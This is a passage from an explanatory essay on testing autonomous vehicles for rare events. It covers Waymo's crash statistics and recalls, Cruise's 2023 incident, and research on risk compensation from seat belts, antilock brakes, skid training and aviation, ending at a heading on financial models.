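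Simulation can shorten testing for dangers that developers already know about. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, use *importance sampling*, which simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur and then corrects for this. If a sudden cut-in happens on one trip in 100,000, the simulator can include it in one trip in ten and count each resulting crash as a ten-thousandth of a crash. The estimate is only as good as the traffic model, which gives any event it leaves out a probability of zero, and reweighting cannot correct that. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, likewise objects that simulators and closed test tracks test only what somebody has thought of.

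Near misses come from the real world, so they can reveal types of event that nobody thought of. If they are also 100 times as common as deaths, a fleet can measure their rate with the same precision in a hundredth of the distance. But to estimate a death rate from near misses, the company has to know how many occur per death, and that ratio may be different for software than for people.

Near misses may be more useful for finding faults than for proving safety. A reader of Koopman's 2026 article suggests that for every robotaxi stuck in floodwater, several had probably driven through shallower water without trouble, and that a company that studied those trips could have acted earlier. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) consider a safety case built on this kind of early response, and warn that it would have to deal with rare events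 that affect many cars at once.

### Fixing surprises one at a time

Developers commonly test autonomous vehicles by driving until something fails, fixing it and driving on. Koopman argues in a 2018 post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety this way. His 2018 slides compare two fleets that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first fleet faces 100 types of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing brings up each type about ten times, and with luck the developers fix them all. The second fleet faces 100,000 types, each occurring once every 100 billion miles, so the same testing brings up only 1% of them. After developers fix those, the fleet averages 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million.

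The arithmetic is right, and it favors the developers by assuming that every fix works. Whether real roads resemble the 100,000-type case is an empirical question, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. We can check with the Good–Turing estimate. Both fleets would log about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. With 100 types, almost none would be one-offs, so the estimated unseen mass would be close to zero. With 100,000 types, about 990 would be one-offs, so the estimate would be 99%. The result depends on how finely the developers sort events, because every event is unique if described in enough detail. A type should therefore include all the events that a single fix would cover.

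The main reply to Koopman is that broader fixes leave fewer types of rare event. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a system that uses semantic reasoning and generative AI to turn rare failures into targeted training. Koopman expects generated data to help with some unusual combinations but probably not to be enough. He also thinks retraining sometimes fails to remove an unwanted behavior, especially in systems that use a single network for the whole driving task.

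Another reply is that we only need to catch enough types to make the remaining risk acceptable. Koopman agrees that this is the right standard, but thinks reaching it is easily a decade away, if possible at all.

A planner can also survive a surprise it has never met if it notices that something is odd. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed down because the scene felt risky. The dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash he couldn't see, and driving between the dog and the person would have caught the leash. He had no earlier example to guide him, but slowing down gave him time to work out what was happening. An intelligent planner can therefore reduce the harm from unseen types without first shrinking the unseen mass.

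Robotaxi companies get some of this ability from remote assistants, people whom the car contacts when it is unsure. Koopman considers them essential, but the car has to detect that it needs help, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. Assistants can also be wrong. In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) describes a robotaxi in Austin that improperly passed a stopped school bus with its red lights on in January 2026, an incident he attributes to the remote assistant. There may also be too few assistants when many cars need help at once, as in a power cut.

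## What the record of automated driving shows

Robotaxi companies have to report crashes and safety defects to the US government, so outsiders can check whether surprises became rarer as a fleet gained experience, and where new ones appeared. Waymo's record is the most useful because the company has driven so many miles while entering new cities and changing its software.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

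Waymo drove its 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash counts below are calculated from the percentages it publishes.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Human drivers, same distance | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
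| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo counts any crash that hurt someone inside or outside the robotaxi, whoever was at fault. It takes its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require it to file. The human rates come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties, with more weight on the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human any-injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in the bottom row would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the other two rows for unreported crashes, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse there than they are.

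Other differences favour Waymo. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, people in old cars, and people who drive through storms, when Waymo can suspend its service. Car age seems to explain little of the gap. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, Waymo's injury claims were 92% below those for all human-driven vehicles and 90% below those for recent models.

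Waymo's researchers developed much of the method, though peer-reviewed journals have published it and anyone can download the data. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, welcomed the data as a help to independent research but did not confirm the results. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found a falling crash rate per mile, which independently checks the trend but not the comparison with human drivers. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it still has too few miles, as expected from RAND's calculation.

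The improvement also varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For front-to-rear crashes the figures are 169 and 88, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, but a car can do less to avoid being hit from behind than to avoid running a red light. Many of these crashes may therefore result from other drivers' errors, which a better model of the road can only partly offset.

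### Whether the cars have become safer

Waymo reported 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 7.1 million driverless miles, and the figure is now 82%. That drop is too small to show that the cars got worse as the service spread. At today's benchmark rate, human drivers would have had only about 27 injury crashes in 7.1 million miles, so one more or one fewer Waymo crash would have moved the early figure by almost four percentage points.

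The overall reduction also depends on the mix of cities. Waymo's injury-crash rate varies fairly little between them, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. If Waymo moved cars from San Francisco to Los Angeles, its overall reduction would fall even if the cars drove as well as before in both cities. The early figure also predates service in Austin and Atlanta, and Waymo has since changed the benchmark to reflect which districts its cars drive in.

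The intermediate figures don't show a clear direction either. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports the company's claims as of December 2025, which were reductions of 80% in injury crashes and 91% in serious ones. These totals also include every mile since the start, so they change slowly when the cars' driving changes.

Airbag crashes are more informative, because Waymo has published an earlier count with its mileage. Its cars had 34 such crashes in the first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. Subtracting these from the current total leaves about 46 in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. The human benchmark fell only from 1.65 to 1.61. The drop in Waymo's rate is probably too large to be chance, although changes in the mix of roads or in how Waymo classifies crashes could explain some of it. The rate of serious collisions therefore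 roughly halved while the service was expanding, which supports the view that greater intelligence reduces surprises.

### Failures that came to light during expansion

Recalls give a different kind of evidence, because a company may have to issue one before anyone is hurt. A robotaxi recall is usually a formal notice of a defect followed by a remote software update.

| Failure | Vehicles recalled | First listed event | First fix | Afterwards |
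|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | Software, by 17 November 2025 | More violations |
| Entering flooded, faster roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | Limits on service, same day | More cars entered floods in May |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | Limits on freeway driving, then software by 29 June | 11 more closed-lane incidents in October and November |
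| Moving off against an officer's signal | 4,488 | 8 May 2026 | Software, by 6 November 2026 | Too early to judge |

Waymo designed its cars to move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. With that software, some cars that had stopped for a school bus on ordinary streets wrongly registered that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The company found the cause in October and finished updating the whole fleet eight weeks after the first known event.

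Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations, one of them moments after a student crossed in front of the car. According to BGR, at least five came after Waymo reported a fix. Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that NHTSA opened a review of the remedy in November 2026 because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. If later changes solved the problem, doing so took about six months instead of eight weeks. Software alone may not have been enough, since Koopman attributes one violation in January to a remote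 assistant.

**Floods.** In San Antonio, an empty robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it away, according to The Washington Times (2026). More examples of flooded roads in the training data might not have helped, because the car detected the water but failed to stop when it might be too deep.

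NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers software going back to March 2022, so the gap may have been four years old. Waymo restricted service in areas and weather with a higher flood risk on the day of the incident, but it was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report in May. Later that month it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). The earlier restrictions had therefore been too narrow, and they depended on predicting where floods would occur, which is a separate problem from driving.

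Waymo had to address freeway construction zones several times. Its recall report to NHTSA lists six cars that drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars found out about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards and slow down if the car might be in one. It also made more remote assistance available.

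Waymo dates the return to freeways to 25 June, while SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) describes passenger service resuming in late July, starting in Phoenix. The earlier date may refer to driving without paying passengers. The new incidents began on 1 October, about two months after passengers returned. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* counts eight from then to 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one of the cases that led to California's ban, a car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, in The Straits Times). Later in November, Waymo recalled its cars again over closed lanes but had no final remedy.

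The software fix may still have worked in the situations it was meant for. A missed ramp sign, a gap between cones and a rolling police roadblock look different to a car, but in each case a normally open road is closed. The repeated failures suggest that Waymo's early fixes covered narrower types of event than road closures in general. These failures fit Koopman's warning about fixing surprises one at a time better than the hope that a few broad fixes will be enough.

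In May 2026 an officer directing traffic signalled by hand for a Waymo to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. An officer's last instruction still applies after the officer disappears from view, but the software did not retain it. Waymo started sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that this recall and the second closed-lane recall each covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet.

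### A power cut that stopped many cars at once

In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo later explained that they treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many requests arrived together that some cars had to wait for an answer and added to the congestion.

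A single dark traffic light was familiar, and the cars had a working way to handle it. The power cut was new because it affected hundreds of intersections at once. The number of assistants then limited how many cars could get help, a problem that testing one car at one intersection would not have revealed. Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

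We can't tell how well that fix works without a similar power cut, but crowds and emergencies have continued to cause trouble. SFist reported that disabled Waymos were probably partly to blame for heavy congestion around the city's fireworks on 4 July 2026. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked state regulators to write rules for autonomous taxis during large events and emergencies.

### New regimes, old gaps and new faults

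Only the freeway incidents clearly support the relocation view, although all of these failures came to light while Waymo was expanding. The freeway incidents clearly resulted from entering new conditions. Construction zones exist on city streets too, but freeway closures involve ramps, higher speeds and open lanes beside the closed ones.

The flood and hand-signal failures look more like old gaps that were discovered late. Expansion still contributed, since a fleet that drives more, and in places with more flash floods, will find such gaps sooner. But the cars could have met either situation in their earlier territory. More driving reveals gaps like these even if the planner never becomes bolder, and each discovery gives the company a chance to fix the gap.

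The feature for getting out of the way had caused no known problem like the school-bus failure until Waymo changed the prediction method that fed into it. The failure came from neither unfamiliar conditions nor a long-standing gap in the software. It is unclear whether the new method predicted other road users better on average, but even an improvement can cause failures elsewhere if other parts of the system relied on how the old version behaved. Miles driven with the old software were therefore weaker evidence about the new software than their number suggested.

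The freeway report also shows that the errors were closely related. Its 13 listed events fell on only three dates, with five on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. Every car runs much the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next is likely to do the same. Human drivers who pass the same cones make more varied mistakes, and some will follow a driver who gets it right. A fleet can therefore have a low average error rate but still make errors in clusters, which can overwhelm a work crew or a team of remote assistants.

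Human drivers also pass stopped school buses and stray into roadworks, so these incidents don't show that people do better in such situations. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass stopped school buses before deciding on that recall. Waymo's cars kept making the same mistake at freeway closures, but without comparable human rates we don't know whether they made it more often than people do.

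### Why disengagement counts are weak evidence

Before robotaxis had driven enough to measure crash rates, people often compared companies by their *disengagements*, the times when a test driver takes over from the software because of a technical failure or another concern. California has required companies to report them annually since 2014. The state's DMV publishes the reports to give insight into each company's testing and cautions that it did not design them for comparing companies.

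Changes in reported disengagement rates are hard to explain by changes in safety. Waymo's rate was about one disengagement per 30,000 miles in 2020 and one per 8,000 in 2021, when it drove almost four times as many test miles. Its software probably did not become nearly four times worse in a year. The rate for Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, improved from about one per 29,000 miles in 2020 to one per 96,000 in 2022, but the company lost its permits the following year.

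Changes in where a company tests can produce such reversals. Suppose a company drives 100,000 test miles on easy streets and has one disengagement per 10,000 miles, 10 in all. Better software then halves the rate on every kind of road, so the company moves half its testing to a crowded downtown, where it now has one disengagement per 4,000 miles instead of one per 2,000. Over the next 100,000 miles, it will have an average of 2.5 disengagements on easy streets and 12.5 downtown. The total rises from 10 to 15 even though the software improved everywhere. This illustrates the relocation view, though here a trained driver is present to prevent most of the harm.

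The count also depends on how cautious the test drivers are and what the company considers reportable. A company can lower it by driving the same easy route all year. The rules apply only to testing permits, so they leave out most of the driving that matters now. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, permit holders logged just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, of which 4.192 million were driverless. Waymo, the only company with a permit for commercial driverless service at the time, had driven 61.5 million miles since 2023.

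### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise's good disengagement rate revealed little about how its cars would handle a rare event. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. Its software classified its collision with her as a side impact and tried to pull over with the woman still under the car, dragging her about 20 feet.

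Even a very good driver might not have avoided the first impact, because another driver's crash put the woman in the robotaxi's path with almost no warning. The second movement was clearly a model error. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but here it put her in more danger. A human driver would probably not have known exactly where she was either, but would have had a strong reason to get out and look.

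Before the October crash, a Cruise car had collided with a fire truck that had its siren and lights on, and the DMV had asked the company to halve its fleet, InsideEVs reports. After the October crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect, which left Waymo as the only company allowed to offer robotaxi rides in the state, according to The Truth About Cars' *California DMV Suspends Cruise Driverless Vehicle Permits*. The DMV said the cars were not safe for public operation and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

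The DMV treated Waymo differently three years later, barring it from freeways, where the incidents had occurred, but letting it continue on surface streets. Waymo's longer record on surface streets probably made this easier to justify, though the incidents had also caused no injuries. When a company can show how its cars perform on each type of road, a regulator can restrict them on one type without suspending the whole service.

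### Weighing fewer injuries against new failures

Most of the doubts about the benchmark, even if correct, would not erase Waymo's advantage over human drivers on surface streets. If the human any-injury rate were only half of Waymo's estimate, its cars would still have had about 64% fewer injury crashes. The failures behind the recalls led to few injuries, and any that happened should already appear in the crash totals for the period. Measured by harm per mile, greater capability has clearly helped on the streets where Waymo has the most experience.

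Waymo also argues that robotaxis could cause a net increase in crashes only if they raised total mileage by more than 80%. That threshold is wrong because the effect on crashes depends on which miles robotaxis replace. At Waymo's reported rates, they could drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. That ratio allows for many empty miles between passengers.

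Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. The 13 events in the June recall and the 11 in the autumn make 24 listed entries into closed roads or lanes, none of which led to a reported injury. If the events were independent, this would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of an injury per entry was below about 12%. They were not independent, so the evidence is weaker than that. A 12% chance of hitting a road worker would be intolerable, and the record does not rule out a risk near that level.

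The freeway problems support a limited version of the relocation view. Waymo's improvement on city streets helped justify a service on faster roads, and the new service brought a kind of failure that the company's fixes had not eliminated after seven months. Only part of the improvement therefore carried over to freeways, and Waymo could not have predicted from its crash rate per mile which part would be missing.

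## Whether people use added safety to take more risk

Waymo opened its freeway service after its cars had done well on city streets. Human drivers face a similar choice whenever their cars, roads or skills improve. They can have fewer crashes, get there faster, or do some of each. *Risk compensation* means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Researchers have argued about its size for fifty years, mostly with evidence from roads, where governments count the deaths.

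### Peltzman's argument

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman proposed that drivers weigh the time they save by driving faster against the higher chance of a crash. If new equipment makes a crash less harmful to the driver, drivers have less reason to hold back, so they will drive faster. This is now known as the *Peltzman effect*.

Suppose new equipment halves the chance that a crash kills the driver. If drivers respond by taking more risk and have 50% more crashes, their deaths still fall by a quarter. If they have twice as many crashes, their deaths stay the same, and if they have more than twice as many, their deaths rise. The equipment doesn't protect pedestrians, so 50% more crashes would mean roughly 50% more pedestrian deaths. Many later studies have therefore looked for evidence of added risk-taking in the deaths of people outside the car.

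Peltzman studied US rules from the mid to late 1960s. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, they required seat belts for all occupants, steering columns that absorb energy, windscreens that resist penetration, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20% higher without such devices. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to national death rates from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption and the share of young drivers, then projected it forward to estimate deaths without the rules. Actual deaths were about as high as the model predicted. The finding he put forward "most confidently" was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). His national data suggested that the rules had saved some occupants at the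 expense of pedestrians, but his comparison of states did not show this pattern. He was more cautious about the cause, calling the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking" in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975).

The method depends on extrapolation, so anything else that changed on American roads after 1965 would look like an effect of the rules. It also relies on trends in published totals, as Robertson (1977) noted in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*. Such totals cannot show whether the cars that hit pedestrians had the new equipment.

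*Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978, and allowed for each vehicle's type and age. Cars built to the federal standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile, and somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Robertson estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. The pedestrian result is hard to reconcile with drivers taking enough extra risk to cancel the whole benefit. They may still have taken some, because dual brakes may have prevented some collisions directly and hidden the effect of a small increase in speed. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset.

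### Wilde's stronger claim

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman, who thought the offset depends on how much the driver values speed and how bad a crash would be. In Wilde's theory of *risk homeostasis*, people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to stay at it, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. The offset should therefore always be complete in the long run, unless something changes the target.

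Wilde therefore favours rewarding people for avoiding accidents. He cites a German scheme that paid professional truck and van drivers 350 marks for every half-year without an at-fault accident. Direct accident costs fell to less than a third in the first year and stayed there for over three decades. In California, drivers offered a free one-year licence extension for each accident-free year had 22% fewer accidents in the first year. These results show that incentives matter, but they don't support Wilde over Peltzman, who would also expect drivers to take more care when an accident loses them a reward.

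Risk homeostasis is difficult to test because people can compensate for added safety in several ways. Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, list three: people may change how they act, switch to another way of travelling, or avoid the risk altogether. When they began their study, this three-way model had little empirical support, and earlier findings on the theory sometimes contradicted one another. O'Neill and Williams, in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, reject Wilde's statement that research on road safety had validated the theory. The strong claim is wrong if a single safety measure produces a lasting fall in deaths without changing anyone's target level of risk, and seat-belt laws come close to testing this.

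### Seat-belt laws

People are more likely to wear a seat belt when they expect danger, so a simple comparison can make belts look harmful. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav addressed this problem by using state seat belt laws. New York passed the first US law in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire followed over the next decade or so. With data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1983–1997, Cohen and Einav first estimated how much each type of law raised belt use, then how deaths changed with the belt use attributable to the laws.

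| Method | Change in occupant deaths per mile when belt use rises by a tenth |
|---|---|
| Allowing for incomes, speed limits and similar factors | +1.1% |
| Also allowing for lasting differences between states | −0.5% |
| Also using only the changes in belt use explained by the laws | −1.3% |

The last row is reliable only if states did not pass laws in response to rising deaths. Cohen and Einav argue that the timing of the laws depended mostly on crowded legislative agendas and disputes about individual rights.

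They found no statistically significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. They also showed that some earlier findings of compensation disappeared once they accounted for people buckling up in response to danger. But only about 5,000 people outside cars died each year, compared with 35,000 inside, so the test could have missed a small increase in careless driving.

The laws also saved fewer lives than the US government expected. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government's figure was 5,536. Compensation could explain some of the gap. Another possible reason is that cautious people are more likely to obey a new belt law, and they crash less often, so belts save fewer of them.

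*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) replicated the results and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut occupant deaths by 5–9%. Weaker laws had smaller effects that depended on the statistical model. The main models again showed no effect on deaths among people outside cars. A few variants showed an increase, including three of the four that gave populous states more weight, but only for states that had strengthened an existing law. Overall, the evidence on seat belts shows that riskier driving does not cancel the whole safety benefit, though it may cancel a small part.

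### Antilock brakes in Munich taxis

A seat belt only makes a difference in a crash or a hard stop. But antilock brakes help drivers stay in control while braking, so drivers can use them to follow more closely or brake later. An analysis of past crashes in Germany had predicted that fitting antilock brakes to every car would reduce severe crashes by 10–15%.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports a test of whether drivers take more risks when their cars are safer. Researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and studied acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. The two groups had different types of crashes but about the same number overall. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated for the added safety, including paying less attention because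 they felt safer and overestimating how well the brakes worked in certain conditions.

This is some of the best evidence for a large offset because it used random assignment, but two American studies found no change in behaviour. In one, NHTSA lent drivers six instrumented cars for two months each, one month with antilock brakes and one without, and found no significant difference in how they drove. In the other, it measured speeds on public roads and found no sign of compensation. Its researchers concluded that behaviour could not explain an apparent increase in single-vehicle crashes among cars with antilock brakes.

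Each study's findings may be correct for the drivers it observed. A taxi driver brakes hundreds of times a shift, soon learns what the brakes can do, and may earn more by driving faster. Someone who borrows a car for a month might never brake hard enough to notice a difference. The lending study was also too small to rule out modest changes. Something other than deliberate risk-taking could also help explain why crashes didn't fall overall in Munich, since drivers can crash because they misunderstand a new braking system.

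### Skid training and confidence

Driver training is closer to an improvement in a planner than seat belts or brakes are, because it is meant to change the person making the decisions rather than the car. Leonard Evans argues in a book published by Science Serving Society that normal driving is "self-paced", so more skilled drivers can choose a harder task.

Norway once required new drivers to return for a second phase of training, with one course on slippery surfaces and another on driving in the dark. *Phase 2 in the Driver Education* (Glad, 1988) found that the slippery-surface course increased accident risk for a couple of years, while the night course reduced it. Both effects appeared only among men. Christensen and Glad (1996) evaluated a Norwegian slippery-road course for drivers of heavy vehicles in three ways. All three pointed to more accidents, but only one result was statistically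 significant.

The International Road Federation's *Training Drivers To Have The Insight To Avoid Emergency Situations* (2014) describes an analysis by Elvik and colleagues that combined six studies of courses in skid recovery and emergency swerving. Crash rates rose in every programme, by 12% for car drivers and 45% for ambulance drivers. *Does increased confidence among novice drivers imply decrease safety* surveyed people who got their licences just before and just after a skid course became part of driver training in 1990. The course made no difference to accidents on slippery roads, although drivers who had taken it were more confident and less afraid of such roads. SWOV's *How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?* concludes that compulsory courses in Norway, Sweden and Finland either had no effect or increased crashes.

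These courses may not have left drivers any more skilled by the time they had to handle a skid. Skids are rare, so drivers get little practice and soon forget what they learned, but they remember that they took the course. They may then drive on a snowy night when they would otherwise have stayed at home. Gregersen tested part of this explanation in *Young drivers' overestimation of their own skill* (1996). He randomly assigned learners to 30 minutes of practice at braking and avoiding obstacles, or to 30 minutes designed to show them how unreliable their skills were. A week later, the first group rated their skill higher than the second group did, but both groups performed equally well.

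The skid studies are therefore mainly evidence about calibration. A driver who has gained confidence but no skill makes the same mistake as the planner in the invented model that underestimated its losses, and has no added skill to make up for it.

Training in *hazard perception*, which teaches drivers to notice dangers before they develop, is the closest match to a better world model. The International Road Federation cites McKenna, Horswill and Alexander, who found that such training reduced risk-taking, while training in vehicle control increased it. If this holds generally, the effect of training on risk-taking depends on which skill improves. Better control makes a given risk easier to handle, but drivers who learn to predict better can discover that the risk was larger than they thought. Better prediction would have the opposite effect on drivers who had overestimated the danger, though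 young drivers seldom do.

Much of this research compares people who may have differed in other ways. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* is a protocol for a planned randomized trial in Pennsylvania. The trial would assign 999 learners aged 16 and 17 to lessons behind the wheel, online hazard training or an unrelated safety course, then compare their crash risk after they get their licences.

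### What decides the size of the offset

James Hedlund, reviewing the research for the journal *Injury Prevention*, wrote that how likely people are to "use up" added safety depends partly on whether they notice the measure, are affected by it, have a reason to change their behavior and are free to do so. The studies above roughly fit these factors. Munich's taxi drivers used their brakes constantly and had a reason to hurry, while someone wearing a seat belt on the way to work may have little use for extra speed.

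The effect of safety equipment also depends on who bears the losses from a crash. Drivers who bear more of them should offset less of the added safety by taking risks, as the German bonus scheme suggests. When pedestrians bear the losses, even a partial offset may do more harm than the equipment prevents.

Recent research has not settled how much extra risk people typically take when they are made safer. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, an Israeli study from 2023, describes earlier findings as mixed. For instance, one study of cyclists found that helmets made no difference to speed, while another found that men rode faster with a helmet and women did not. A meta-analysis cited in the Israeli study found that helmets reduce injuries, with limited evidence of any downside.

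Some common methods can also hide compensation. *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control* (af Wåhlberg and Dorn, 2024) examines a system that brakes individual wheels to stop a car from sliding. Researchers often judge such a system by comparing crashes it should prevent with crashes it should not affect. Suppose a group of cars without the system has 100 loss-of-control crashes and 100 rear-end crashes. A similar group with the system has 60 and 120, because its drivers have become less careful. The ratio falls from 1 to 0.5, which looks like a 50% reduction in loss-of-control crashes. The true reduction is 40%, and total crashes fall by only 10%.

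### The law of stretched systems

Organizations can also use added safety to take more risk, even when no one feels safer. David Woods, an engineer who studies how complex systems fail, popularized the *law of stretched systems*, which he credits to Larry Hirschhorn. According to this law, people run every system near its capacity and soon use any increase in capacity to do more or work faster. A hospital that buys a faster scanner will probably book more patients, so its schedule will be as full as before when an emergency happens.

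Commercial aviation has had decades of such improvements. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death per boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019. At the earlier risk, nearly 13,000 of the 2019 passengers would have died. The risks for each period imply about 900 deaths in 1970 and 330 in 2019, so estimated deaths fell even though traffic grew almost fifteenfold.

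Airlines did use some of the added safety to fly twin-engine aircraft farther from airports. US rules once kept most twin-engine airliners within an hour of an airport, in case an engine failed. From 1985, regulators allowed approved aircraft to fly up to two hours away, and later three, which opened direct routes across oceans. Approval required proof of reliability, with a target of about 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 hours for the two-hour limit and 0.02 for the three-hour limit. If failures are independent, the chance that the remaining engine also fails on the way to an airport is 1 in 10,000 over two hours at the first rate, and about 1 in 17,000 over three hours at the second. Aircraft could fly farther from an airport only after their engines had improved by more than enough to offset the added risk. Regulators also restricted the same mechanic from servicing both engines, since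 one person's mistake could make both fail.

Airlines have strong reasons to accept such limits. A crash kills their crew, destroys an expensive aircraft and frightens customers. Investigators publish the causes of accidents, so airlines can improve their procedures after another airline's surprise. Pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators throughout their careers, so their skills don't fade in the way that made skid courses dangerous. Much of the growth also involved little that was new. Airliners cruise at about the same speed as in the 1960s, and the supersonic Concorde stopped flying in 2003. New designs could still cause severe surprises. Two Boeing 737 Max crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after new flight-control software responded to faulty sensor readings.

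The law of stretched systems describes airline schedules better than airline crashes. Full aircraft and tight connections leave little slack when something goes wrong. In December 2022, a winter storm and an overloaded crew-scheduling system led Southwest Airlines to cancel nearly 17,000 flights. Regulators set a minimum for safety but left airlines largely free to use up their spare capacity, so the surprises moved from crashes to schedules.

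### How far the comparison with planners goes

Peltzman's argument applies to any planner with a goal that bolder action serves better, even one that doesn't enjoy speed. A delivery company with a more accurate traffic model can promise narrower arrival windows and may miss as many of them as before. Banks have borrowed more when their measured risk was low, and companies hand longer tasks to AI systems as these become more reliable. Traffic and speed limits restrict how much risk drivers can add to a journey, but such planners may not face similar limits. The modest offsets found for seat belts could therefore underestimate the offset for a company that can enter a new market.

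The comparison with drivers is weaker when a planner measures its own errors. A new driver may never skid after the course, and so never learn that they have lost the skill. A planner that logs every prediction can check within days whether an upgrade improved its accuracy, but only in conditions where it has already acted.

A planner with a single fixed goal may also have no use for the extra safety margin. Landing in a stronger crosswind than the flight requires doesn't help an aircraft's landing software meet its goal, so a better model should make its landings safer. But the airline might respond by scheduling flights in weather that used to close the airport. To predict whether surprises will increase, we would need to know what the airline wants and what the regulator will allow, as well as how the software works.

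## Financial models, leverage and losses from 1998 to 2008

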